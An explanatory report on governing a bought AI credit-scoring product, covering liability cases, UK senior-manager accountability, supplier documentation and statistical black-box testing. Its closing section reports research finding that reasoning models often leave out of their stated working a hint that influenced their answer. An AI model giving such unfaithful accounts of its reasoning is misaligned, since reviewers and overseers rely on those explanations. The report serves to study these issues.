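In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, a job applicant is suing the supplier directly. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleges that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, a different role from selling them a spreadsheet.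 In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Under US employment law, an agent's liability is in addition to the employer's.

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't negligent. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and that could include a model's developer. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work.

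A patient hurt by a faulty scan reader could therefore claim from the company that made it. Someone wrongly refused a loan could not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own. The lender couldn't claim either, since it is a company. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025. How much the lender can recover from its supplier will mostly depend on their contract.

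### Many hands and the nearest human

Even when the law holds the lender responsible, someone inside the lender has to answer for the results. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when so many officials contribute to it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, pointing out that teams build software from parts made by other teams, often in other companies.

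At the lender, a procurement officer compared prices, a lawyer read the contract, an IT manager connected the product and the credit team set the cut-off. Suppose nobody checked how the score treated self-employed people. Each of the four did their own task reasonably well and could fairly say the check was somebody else's job.

Blame may then fall on the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that a human operator with little control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused on errors by operators and pilots. Such case studies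 show how the pattern works but can't establish how common it is.

In a later case, the person overseeing the system may have been partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

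The lender's loan officers are in a similar position. Even if one of them did miss a payslip, disciplining that person would not fix the rushed reviews that made the mistake likely.

### Senior managers and the UK regulator

British financial regulation deals with responsibility spread across many people by naming individuals in advance. The Senior Managers regime gives named individuals responsibility for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. To penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area, a regulator must show that the manager failed to take such steps.

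A regulator has already used the regime to fine an executive who relied too heavily on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer platform and locked many customers out of their accounts. Another company in the same group had run the project, with the help of numerous subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly managed and supervised the supplier. The case didn't involve AI, but a senior manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them takes much the same risk.

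The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, examined how well such rules would cope with AI up to 2030 and beyond. It placed AI on a scale of five roles for the human, which TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* matches to the strength of the regime:

| Human's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers regime |
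|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Holds up |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Holds up |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Holds up |
| Approver | Prepares an action, and the person authorises it | Under strain |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the person monitors | Under strain |

The lender's present product belongs in the consultant row. The upgrade that sends refusal letters automatically would move it straight to the bottom row. The review warned that regulators might struggle to identify who was responsible for systems in that row.

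The Mills Review stated that "firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes", including where they don't directly control how a model behaves or changes, according to a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. It recommended clearer guidance on what reasonable steps a senior manager should take. CMS's *The Mills Review* describes how that duty applies as an open question, although respondents to the review had not asked for new rules specific to AI.

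Some guidance followed on 19 October 2026, when the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The guidance explains how to apply existing rules and adds no AI-specific ones. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too much on their AI providers. A press alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) sums up the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

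The examples came from the FCA's supervision, its meetings with industry, and firms that had joined its AI testing programmes. They can illustrate what goes wrong, but not how common these problems are among firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The FCA has been firmer about who answers for AI agents than about how. In November it set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the government aims to halve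 the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Whether it can do both will depend on what it cuts. Reducing paperwork for routine appointments would do little harm, but vaguer records of who is responsible for what would bring back the problem of many hands.

### Naming owners at the lender

TLT advises firms that it won't be enough to say a person is "in the loop". They should record what that person is there to do, what information the person receives, when they can intervene and how they escalate a concern. The lender can apply the same approach to its managers by naming one owner for each of four decisions:

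| Decision | Owner | What the owner needs to know | What the owner can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Chief operating officer | Who is behind the product, how they tested it and what they won't disclose | Refuse to sign or renew |
| Use | Head of lending | Which loans and applicants the product suits | Restrict the product or send cases to staff |
| Monitoring | Chief risk officer | Errors, complaints and defaults for each group of applicants, and any changes by the supplier | Demand data and order an investigation |
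| Shutdown | Operations manager on duty | The agreed warning signs and the fallback process | Stop the product immediately |

The register should name a person beside each job title, and a deputy to cover holidays and sickness. Not all of these people will be senior managers under the regime, so each should report to someone who is.

The chief risk officer monitors the product because the other candidates have reasons to favour it. The chief operating officer chose it, and it helps the head of lending meet targets. For a similar reason, the operations manager can stop the product without asking anyone, but restarting it requires the chief risk officer's agreement. Restarting at the wrong time could produce another batch of unfair refusals, which would be more serious than the delay from a wrongly timed stop.

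Suppose the chief risk officer finds that self-employed applicants are approved at 70% of the rate for employees. The head of lending sends their applications to staff while the lender investigates. The chief operating officer asks the supplier what self-employed records it trained the score on, and agrees to renew the £240,000 contract only if it gives a proper answer. If refusals jump one afternoon, the operations manager stops the product without waiting for the investigation.

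Nobody will expect the operations manager to use their authority to stop the system unless the lender has a workable alternative. Reviewing 480 applications a day by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 160 hours, or 20 people working eight-hour days. A lender without those people needs a simpler scorecard in reserve, or has to accept that applicants will wait.

Named owners can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. A chief risk officer who can't get data from the supplier is in much the same position as a loan officer who has a minute per file. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* suggests that boards ask management how the firm knows its AI is working as intended, and how it will know when it isn't. If management can't answer because the supplier won't provide the information, the owner should record that in writing, along with what they asked for and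 when. The board then has to decide whether to restrict the product, replace it or accept the risk in its own name.

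## Getting usable documents from the supplier

The lender's chief risk officer needs error rates, and its head of lending needs to know which applicants the product suits. Much of that information comes from the supplier or from companies further up the chain. AI companies already write several kinds of document that contain parts of it, but most are for other readers, such as researchers, regulators or engineers building on a model. The lender therefore has to know which document to ask for and what it is likely to leave out.

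### Model cards, system cards and datasheets

A model card is a short description of a model, usually written by the company that trained it. Researchers proposed the format in 2019 to make clear what a model was for and to discourage people from using it where it worked badly. A good card lists the model's intended uses, test results for different groups of people, and known weaknesses. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares model cards to the nutrition labels on food.

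The lender can use a model card to judge whether a model suits a task, if the card covers the right model. The developer's card describes the foundation model before the supplier adapted it to loans, so high scores in mathematics or coding don't show how the finished product handles a plumber's bank statements. Only the supplier can write a card for the adapted model, and the lender should ask for that card first.

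A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. It should explain what could go wrong and what the developer has done about it. But Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that the largest developers concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Those subjects matter a great deal to governments, but a loan officer could read the whole card without learning how often the model misjudges someone's income.

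A datasheet records who collected a dataset and why, whom it covers, and how it was labelled and cleaned. The lender would use it to check whether the training data included people like its own applicants. Three companies could each write one for the loan-screening product. The data company's would probably be the most useful and the easiest to produce, because a firm that sells loan records should know how many of the borrowers were self-employed. The developer may have gathered text from millions of web pages and have little idea who is in it. Even a complete datasheet doesn't show how well a model performs, and a model can do badly on a group that its training data covers well.

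### What the EU AI Act requires companies to write

The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight, and the maintenance and updates the system needs. Of all the documents the Act requires, these instructions come closest to what a reviewer needs, because they should explain how to interpret the output and when to distrust it.

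The list requires the supplier to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", so a supplier that had never looked at self-employed applicants might decide that the item didn't apply. It also doesn't require the supplier to name the developer or hand over the test reports behind its accuracy figures. The duty doesn't begin until December 2027 for credit scoring, and it may never apply to this British lender, but the lender can still use the list as a template.

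Those test reports belong in the technical file, which the supplier must complete before it sells the system. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file contains the design choices and the reasons for them, datasheets for the training data, any pre-trained components from other companies, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The chief risk officer would find answers to most of their questions in it. However, according to the Commission's *Article 11*, the file is meant to give national authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some products) what they need to check compliance. Neither text gives the deployer a right to see the file.

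For credit scoring, the supplier does its own assessment, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file unless a regulator asks for it. Small and medium-sized suppliers can also use a simplified form. Even so, a supplier that sells in the EU will have to write this information down, so sending the lender a signed test report and a datasheet would take little extra work.

The developer has separate documentation duties, which already apply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to prepare two sets of documents. One is for regulators, who can request it, and includes the results of the developer's evaluations. The other is for companies that build on the model, such as the lender's supplier. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires this second set to cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, licence and input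 formats, along with the type and origin of its data. It doesn't require evaluation results, so a supplier could receive everything on the list without learning how often the model is wrong.

The supplier can argue for more, because Article 53 also requires the documents to give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer can answer that the same provision protects its trade secrets. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents, although they must still publish a summary of their training content. The lender can read that summary itself, but it can get the rest only through its supplier.

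Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as meant for companies building on the model, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. Signatories may have to adapt what they provide as markets and technology change, to keep it useful to these readers. The form should make developers' answers easier to compare, but like Annex XII it covers the model in general, so developers can't use it to report how a lender's product treats that lender's applicants.

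### Ingredients lists and certificates

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product, with their versions, origins and licences. A model card, by contrast, describes how a model performs and what it is intended for. The lender might use a bill of materials to fill gaps in its table of suppliers. Two existing formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and training data. Sheh and Geappen point out that neither format focuses mainly on performance or intended use.

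The list is most useful when something goes wrong with a component. A lender with an up-to-date list could check whether a breach at a model-hosting platform affected anything it used, much as a food manufacturer can use batch numbers to recall only the contaminated jars. But the list doesn't show how the components affect one another. Many lists would also miss components that affect the output, such as system prompts and the documents a product looks up while it runs. A British project called TAIBOM aims to cover the whole chain, from training data to results, but when Sheh and Geappen wrote, it dealt only with single neural networks.

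Suppliers often answer questions about their AI with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To get certified, a company has to show an outside auditor that it has AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Older schemes such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 mainly cover the security of information and services. A certificate is reasonable evidence that the supplier is well organised, and a supplier without procedures probably won't have test records to share.

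An audit of how a supplier manages its AI is poor evidence that a particular system works, because the auditor doesn't retest every product. Suppose the supplier's procedure is to run its loan-scoring system on 50,000 past loans before each release and count the good borrowers it would have refused. The supplier's limit is 0.5%. The test finds 140 wrong refusals, or 0.28%, so a manager approves the release. The auditor later finds every record in order but doesn't repeat the test.

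But only 1,000 of those 50,000 loans went to self-employed people. The score wrongly refuses 42 of them, or 4.2%, compared with 0.2% of employees. If the same rates hold for the lender's 8,000 employed and 2,000 self-employed applicants each month, the score would wrongly refuse 16 employees and 84 self-employed people. That would be 1% of all applicants, twice the supplier's limit, even though everyone followed the procedure and the certificate is still valid.

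The lender should therefore check what a certificate covers, which may be only one office or product line, and whether it belongs to the supplier or only to the developer. The lender should then ask for the records that the certified procedure produced. In this example, the breakdown by type of employment would be far more useful than the certificate.

### How much developers disclose

The most recent broad evidence on developers is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports on their main model, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge or add to the results, which raised scores by almost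 ten points on average.

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and half as many companies submitted reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was real. Some of it was, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

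The total score is a poor guide for a lender, because many of the items have little to do with checking a loan refusal. Writer, one of the three top scorers, got full marks for disclosing its computing resources but 40% on risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got nothing for computing resources and 60% on risks. The lender would do better to look up the items that it can use:

| What the lender might want from the developer | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
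|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| How it numbers and retires versions | 7 at most |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The last item matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to handle new cases. None of the 13 developers gave enough information for a buyer to rule this out, so the lender shouldn't rely much on the capability results that 12 of them published. The companies also averaged only 15% for disclosing the size, languages, subjects and accessibility of their training data.

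Developers that sell mainly to businesses were more open. The four in the index scored about five times as high as the rest on items about data, computing and other resources, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Their average covers only four companies, and IBM's perfect score on those items raises it considerably.

A deployer can look up its developer in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, which collects all 13 reports. The reports cover models from 2025, so the deployer would have to check newer models itself, perhaps with help from an AI agent. Wan and colleagues tried an agent on six companies. It found information that people had missed on an average of 13 items per company, and missed information that people had found on an average of eight. It also returned irrelevant material,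 which an expert had to remove.

Disclosure about AI agents is worse, particularly for the kind that businesses buy. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They relied on public information and corrections from the companies, and didn't test the agents. Eight of the facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries. The share missing was 66% for business agents, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products.

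Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is not a good substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Certificates and compliance standards were much easier to find, and only five agents had none. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, listed several, and the company reported hiring a security firm to try to break into it, but gave no method or results. Suppliers may have done tests they didn't publish, and some may share results privately with customers. But a buyer comparing products from public information would learn more about suppliers' certifications than about how their agents behave.

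Buyers are partly responsible for the lack of usable documents, since many don't ask for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were standard boilerplate. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts had no transparency clause, and one strong clause in a long contract might be enough. The article proposes that states require a fact sheet from every AI vendor before awarding or renewing a contract.

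### Why suppliers hold back

Trade secrecy is the most common reason for withholding information, and it has some merit. A developer that spent heavily on choosing its data and computing methods would lose an advantage by publishing them. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from revealing their training data, and that disclosing a model's risks could expose them to claims from people it harms. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business. But IBM said the model it reported on cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to protect.

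The trade secrecy argument is much weaker for the information the lender needs most. Knowing that the score wrongly refuses 4.2% of self-employed borrowers doesn't let a competitor rebuild it. The supplier may want to withhold that figure because it is embarrassing, but that is a separate reason from trade secrecy. Courts and regulators can examine a trade secrecy claim in a dispute over an applicant's explanation, but the lender needs the figure before there is a dispute.

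Security is a better reason to withhold some details. If the supplier published the exact weight of each factor, applicants could rearrange their accounts to pass. But the supplier could still show the weights to a few people at the lender. Companies can also exaggerate the danger. Eight of the 13 developers in the index described how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

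Cost is a problem for small suppliers. Suppose answering one customer's questionnaire takes 40 hours at £75 an hour. The £3,000 cost is little more than 1% of what the lender pays each year. But if 30 customers each send a different questionnaire, the supplier spends £90,000 a year and will probably start pasting in stock answers. Lenders could get better answers by agreeing on a common set of questions. One developer that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although all three top scorers sell to businesses.

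Some suppliers don't know the answer. IBM and Writer reported to the index that they lacked information from deployers about how people used their models. The lender has to supply part of the answer by describing its customers and loans and sharing its default figures.

Confidential inspection can overcome some of the secrecy. The supplier might let the lender's statistician read the technical file in a secure online folder, without making copies. The statistician could then confirm that the test covered self-employed borrowers and note the results. This only works if the lender employs a statistician, and the lender may learn things it can't tell an applicant. The two companies should agree beforehand which findings the lender can use in its explanations and show to its regulator.

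If the supplier won't let a customer examine the material, an independent assessor can examine it and report conclusions. One assessment could also serve many customers, which would reduce the cost. But assessors depend on whoever pays them, and a supplier that sets the scope can exclude awkward questions. The lender should find out who chose the assessor, which version they examined, what they couldn't see and what would have counted as a failure. A one-page letter confirming that an assessment took place has the same weakness as a certificate.

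Another possibility is to give each reader only the part they need. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the research directions from a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts. It suggests judging such arrangements by whether developers, deployers, regulators, affected people and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. At the lender, a loan officer might see the reasons for one score, the chief risk officer the error rates and an assessor the underlying records. The workshop collected expert opinion and didn't test whether this works. None of these arrangements can provide information that no company in the chain has recorded.

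### The lender's document request

The lender should send its request before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. Eight questions are enough for a first round, and a supplier that tests its product properly should be able to answer most of them from existing records.

| Request | An answer that helps | An answer that fills the form |
|---|---|---|
| List the main components and their versions | The model's name and version, the date the supplier adapted it, and the source of the loan records | "We use leading AI models" |
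| Which loans and applicants did you design and test it for? | "Personal loans up to £15,000. We haven't tested it on anyone with under a year of accounts" | "Suitable for all consumer lending" |
| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | "It refused 98 of 49,000 good employed borrowers and 42 of 1,000 self-employed ones" | "Under 0.3% wrong refusals" |
| What data did you adapt it with? | "UK loans from 2019 to 2023, of which 2% went to self-employed people" | "Large, diverse, high-quality data" |
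| What reasons will our reviewers see, and how did you check them? | "The three largest factors. We changed each one in 500 cases to see whether the score moved as expected" | "Fully explainable AI" |
| What changed in the past year? | The date of each update, with test results from before and after | "We improve our models continuously" |
| What are its known faults? | "It sometimes reads irregular deposits as missing income. Send those cases to staff" | "No material issues" |
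| What don't you know, or won't you tell us? | "We don't know whether the developer tested it on credit decisions. We asked in June and it declined" | "Confidential" |

Some of the answers in the right-hand column may be true. The supplier's wrong refusals were under 0.3% in its test, but nobody at the lender could act on that number. The head of lending can use the breakdown to decide which refusals to recheck. The score rejects about 400 self-employed applicants a month, or 19 each working day, and one person could recheck them all at 20 minutes each. If the supplier's error rates hold at the lender, 84 of those 400 rejections are wrong, or about one in five. Without the breakdown, the reviewer would have to search all 4,640 monthly refusals, of which only about one in 46 is wrong.

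Jenkins and colleagues offer a good standard for judging these documents. Each has to be faithful to how the system behaves, current, and specific enough to help someone decide whether to allow, stop or reverse an action. The lender can check whether a document is current by comparing its version and date with the product it is buying. To judge whether an answer is specific enough, the lender can give it to a loan officer with a few old applications and ask what they would do differently. Faithfulness is harder to check because a supplier can be sincere but mistaken about its product, so the lender also has to run its own tests.

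"We don't know" belongs in the middle column, among the answers that help, because the lender then knows which information is missing. Similarly, Wan and colleagues let a developer earn the point by admitting that it lacked a piece of information and naming the company that had it. The lender can then ask that company, run its own tests or avoid using the product for the applicants concerned.

If the supplier offers the upgrade that sends refusal letters by itself, the lender should also request test results for the whole agent, a sample log of every step in one application, and instructions for stopping one agent without shutting down the rest. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the product entirely, and the operations manager would want to know about any such limit before the first letter goes out.

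## Testing a system whose workings are hidden

The lender can check the supplier's answers through black-box testing, which means feeding applications into the product and examining the results without seeing the code. This matters most for bought systems, since only 24% of firms in the Bank of England's survey claimed deep knowledge of them, compared with 77% for their own systems.

### What hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis model

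Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and kept the details proprietary. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

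Epic's documents report an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

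The alerts would also have taken a lot of staff time. Doctors who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert, they would have had to examine 109 to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours. A buyer comparing two suppliers' figures should therefore check whether each is based on patients or alerts.

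Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first, and a study of one hospital can't show how a model performs elsewhere. But later results varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals where it got them, but they didn't reflect how the model performed at hospitals at the bottom of that range.

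Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the original as a regression model with fixed weights and the replacement as a more complex model that trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like a real improvement, although the hospitals differed from those in the earlier tests. Performance still varied widely between institutions, most alerts were still false alarms, and the researchers advised each hospital to run its own validation. Local training makes that advice more important, because two hospitals with the same product now have different models.

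Epic had not published the first version of its sepsis model, although the model was simple enough for a statistician to read. Wong and colleagues still found that it worked badly in Michigan, using its scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis.

### What inputs and outputs can reveal

Black-box tests are good at measuring how often a system fails and poor at explaining why. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to study a model's internal workings, and to see material such as its training data and the developer's own test results. For the lender, the access it needs depends on the question:

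| What the lender wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the product wrongly refuse people? | Past applications with known answers |
| Does a particular detail change the result? | A test copy of the product that accepts altered applications |
| Which company's component caused a fault? | The output of each component, from the supplier |
| Did the model see the test cases in training? | The developer's and supplier's training records |
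| Could an unusual combination of details set off a fault that nobody has thought of? | Access to the model's internals, and specialists who may still miss it |

The lender cannot test every possible combination of application details from the outside. Even 20 yes-or-no details produce 1,048,576 different applications, and real applications contain far more information, including bank statements. The lender can only test a sample of ordinary cases and then test more closely where it expects trouble.

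A lender that tests a supplier's AI system with altered credit applications should ask for a separate test copy, because running them through the live product might leave false credit searches on real people's files.

### Building the lender's test

The lender first decides what counts as a serious error, and writes this down before anyone sees a result. Otherwise staff will be tempted to reclassify embarrassing failures as minor ones. Serious errors might include refusing anyone who met the lending policy and could afford the loan, and approving anyone who couldn't afford it. A clumsy sentence in a letter wouldn't count, but a false reason for a refusal might need its own category.

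Next, the organisation needs cases with known answers, which are harder to get in lending than in medicine. A hospital eventually learns, for most patients, whether they had sepsis, but a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Its repayment records therefore leave out everyone it turned away, and a product could do well on those records and still refuse many people who would have repaid.

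The lender should therefore draw its test cases at random from all recent applications, including refusals. Two experienced underwriters decide each case separately, without seeing the product's score, and a third settles any disagreement. The test can be only as precise as their judgement. If the first two disagree on 5% of 300 cases, those 15 doubtful answers could easily hide an error rate of 1%, or three cases. Some lenders also approve a few applicants who fell just below the cut-off and see whether they repay, which is slower but gives firmer answers.

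The test cases should be too recent to have been in the training data, and the lender shouldn't give them to the supplier, which could adjust its product to pass them. The lender should also run each application through both the supplier's score and its own affordability rule, because the two together can treat people worse than either does alone.

After that, the lender can change one detail at a time. Suppose it resubmits, unchanged, the applications of 200 self-employed people who passed. Four now fail, because the product doesn't always give the same result for the same application. The lender then keeps each applicant's yearly income the same but spreads it unevenly over the months, and 26 fail. About four of those would probably have failed anyway, so the pattern of deposits probably caused about 22 of the refusals, or 11% of the applicants.

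The altered applications have to remain believable. Changing "self-employed" to "employed" without adding payslips makes the application inconsistent, and the product may react to that inconsistency. Changing one detail at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two details occur together, such as irregular income and a recent change of address.

The lender should also compare how the product treats different groups of people. Approval rates alone are ambiguous, because one group may have lower incomes or larger debts. It is more informative to compare how often the product refused applicants in each group whom the underwriters would have approved. If the lender does not record ethnicity, it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

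Finally, the lender records the product release and underlying model version it tested, the settings, its own cut-off, the date, and every input and output. The supplier may refuse to reveal its system prompt, but it can provide a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text that changes if anyone edits it. The lender can then tell, without reading the hidden instructions, that they have changed and that it needs to test again.

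### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the lender tests 300 representative applications and finds no serious errors. The product could still be making 100 serious errors a month.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of one application being free of serious errors is 1 − p, and the chance of 300 in a row is (1 − p)^300. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

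(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.0099, or about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. Here 3 ÷ 300 is 1%, or 100 of 10,000 applications.

From this test, the lender can rule out only error rates much above 1%, at 95% confidence. The result doesn't mean that the product probably makes 100 errors, and it may make none. The product in the earlier example, whose true rate of wrong refusals was exactly 1%, would have had about a one in twenty chance of passing this test without an error.

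| Cases tested, with no serious errors | Highest rate the test can't rule out | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Detecting rare failures takes a large sample because a small one will usually miss them. A product that makes a serious error in one application out of 1,000 would pass the 300-case test without an error 74% of the time, and then make about 120 serious errors a year. Putting 3,000 cases through the product would cost £6,000 at £2 an application. The underwriters' time would cost more, because two of them spending 20 minutes each on every case would need 2,000 hours, more than one person works in a year.

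Random sampling can miss very rare failures, so the lender will do better to search for them deliberately by testing applications with missing pages, joint accounts, or a year in which the applicant was on maternity leave. These cases aren't representative, so the lender can't use them to estimate how often the failures occur.

Small groups cause the same difficulty. A representative sample of 300 contains about 60 self-employed people. If all 60 cases are clean, the lender still can't rule out a rate as high as 5% for this group, or 100 of its 2,000 self-employed applicants each month. If only 1% of applicants have recently arrived in the UK, the sample will contain about three of them. The rule of three is inaccurate with so few cases, but the full calculation gives an upper limit of 63% even if all three are clean, so the lender would learn almost nothing from the test about how the product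 treats recent arrivals.

The lender can fix this by sampling each group separately. Suppose it tests 300 self-employed applicants and 300 employees, and finds 13 serious errors among the self-employed and one among the employees. The error rate for the self-employed is 4.3%, and the true figure probably lies between about 2% and 7%. Combining the results would give 14 errors in 600, or 2.3%, which overstates the overall rate because self-employed people make up half of the test but only a fifth of real applicants. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of real applicants gives 1.1%.

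These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble future applications. Three hundred applications from one broker in one week might all share the same quirk. The lender also can't keep changing the product and retesting it on the same cases until it gets a clean result, because with enough retests a faulty product will eventually pass by luck.

If the lender buys the agent upgrade, it should test the agent on whole applications, from the first step to the letter. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects them, it will complete only about 98% of applications without a mistake. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy per step even though about 200 applications a month contained a mistake.

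### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

In 2025, several groups of researchers tested whether the reasons that language models give for their answers are true.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), studied models that write out their working before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint included, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so they checked whether the working mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that mentioned it, so a thorough explanation is not necessarily a trustworthy one.

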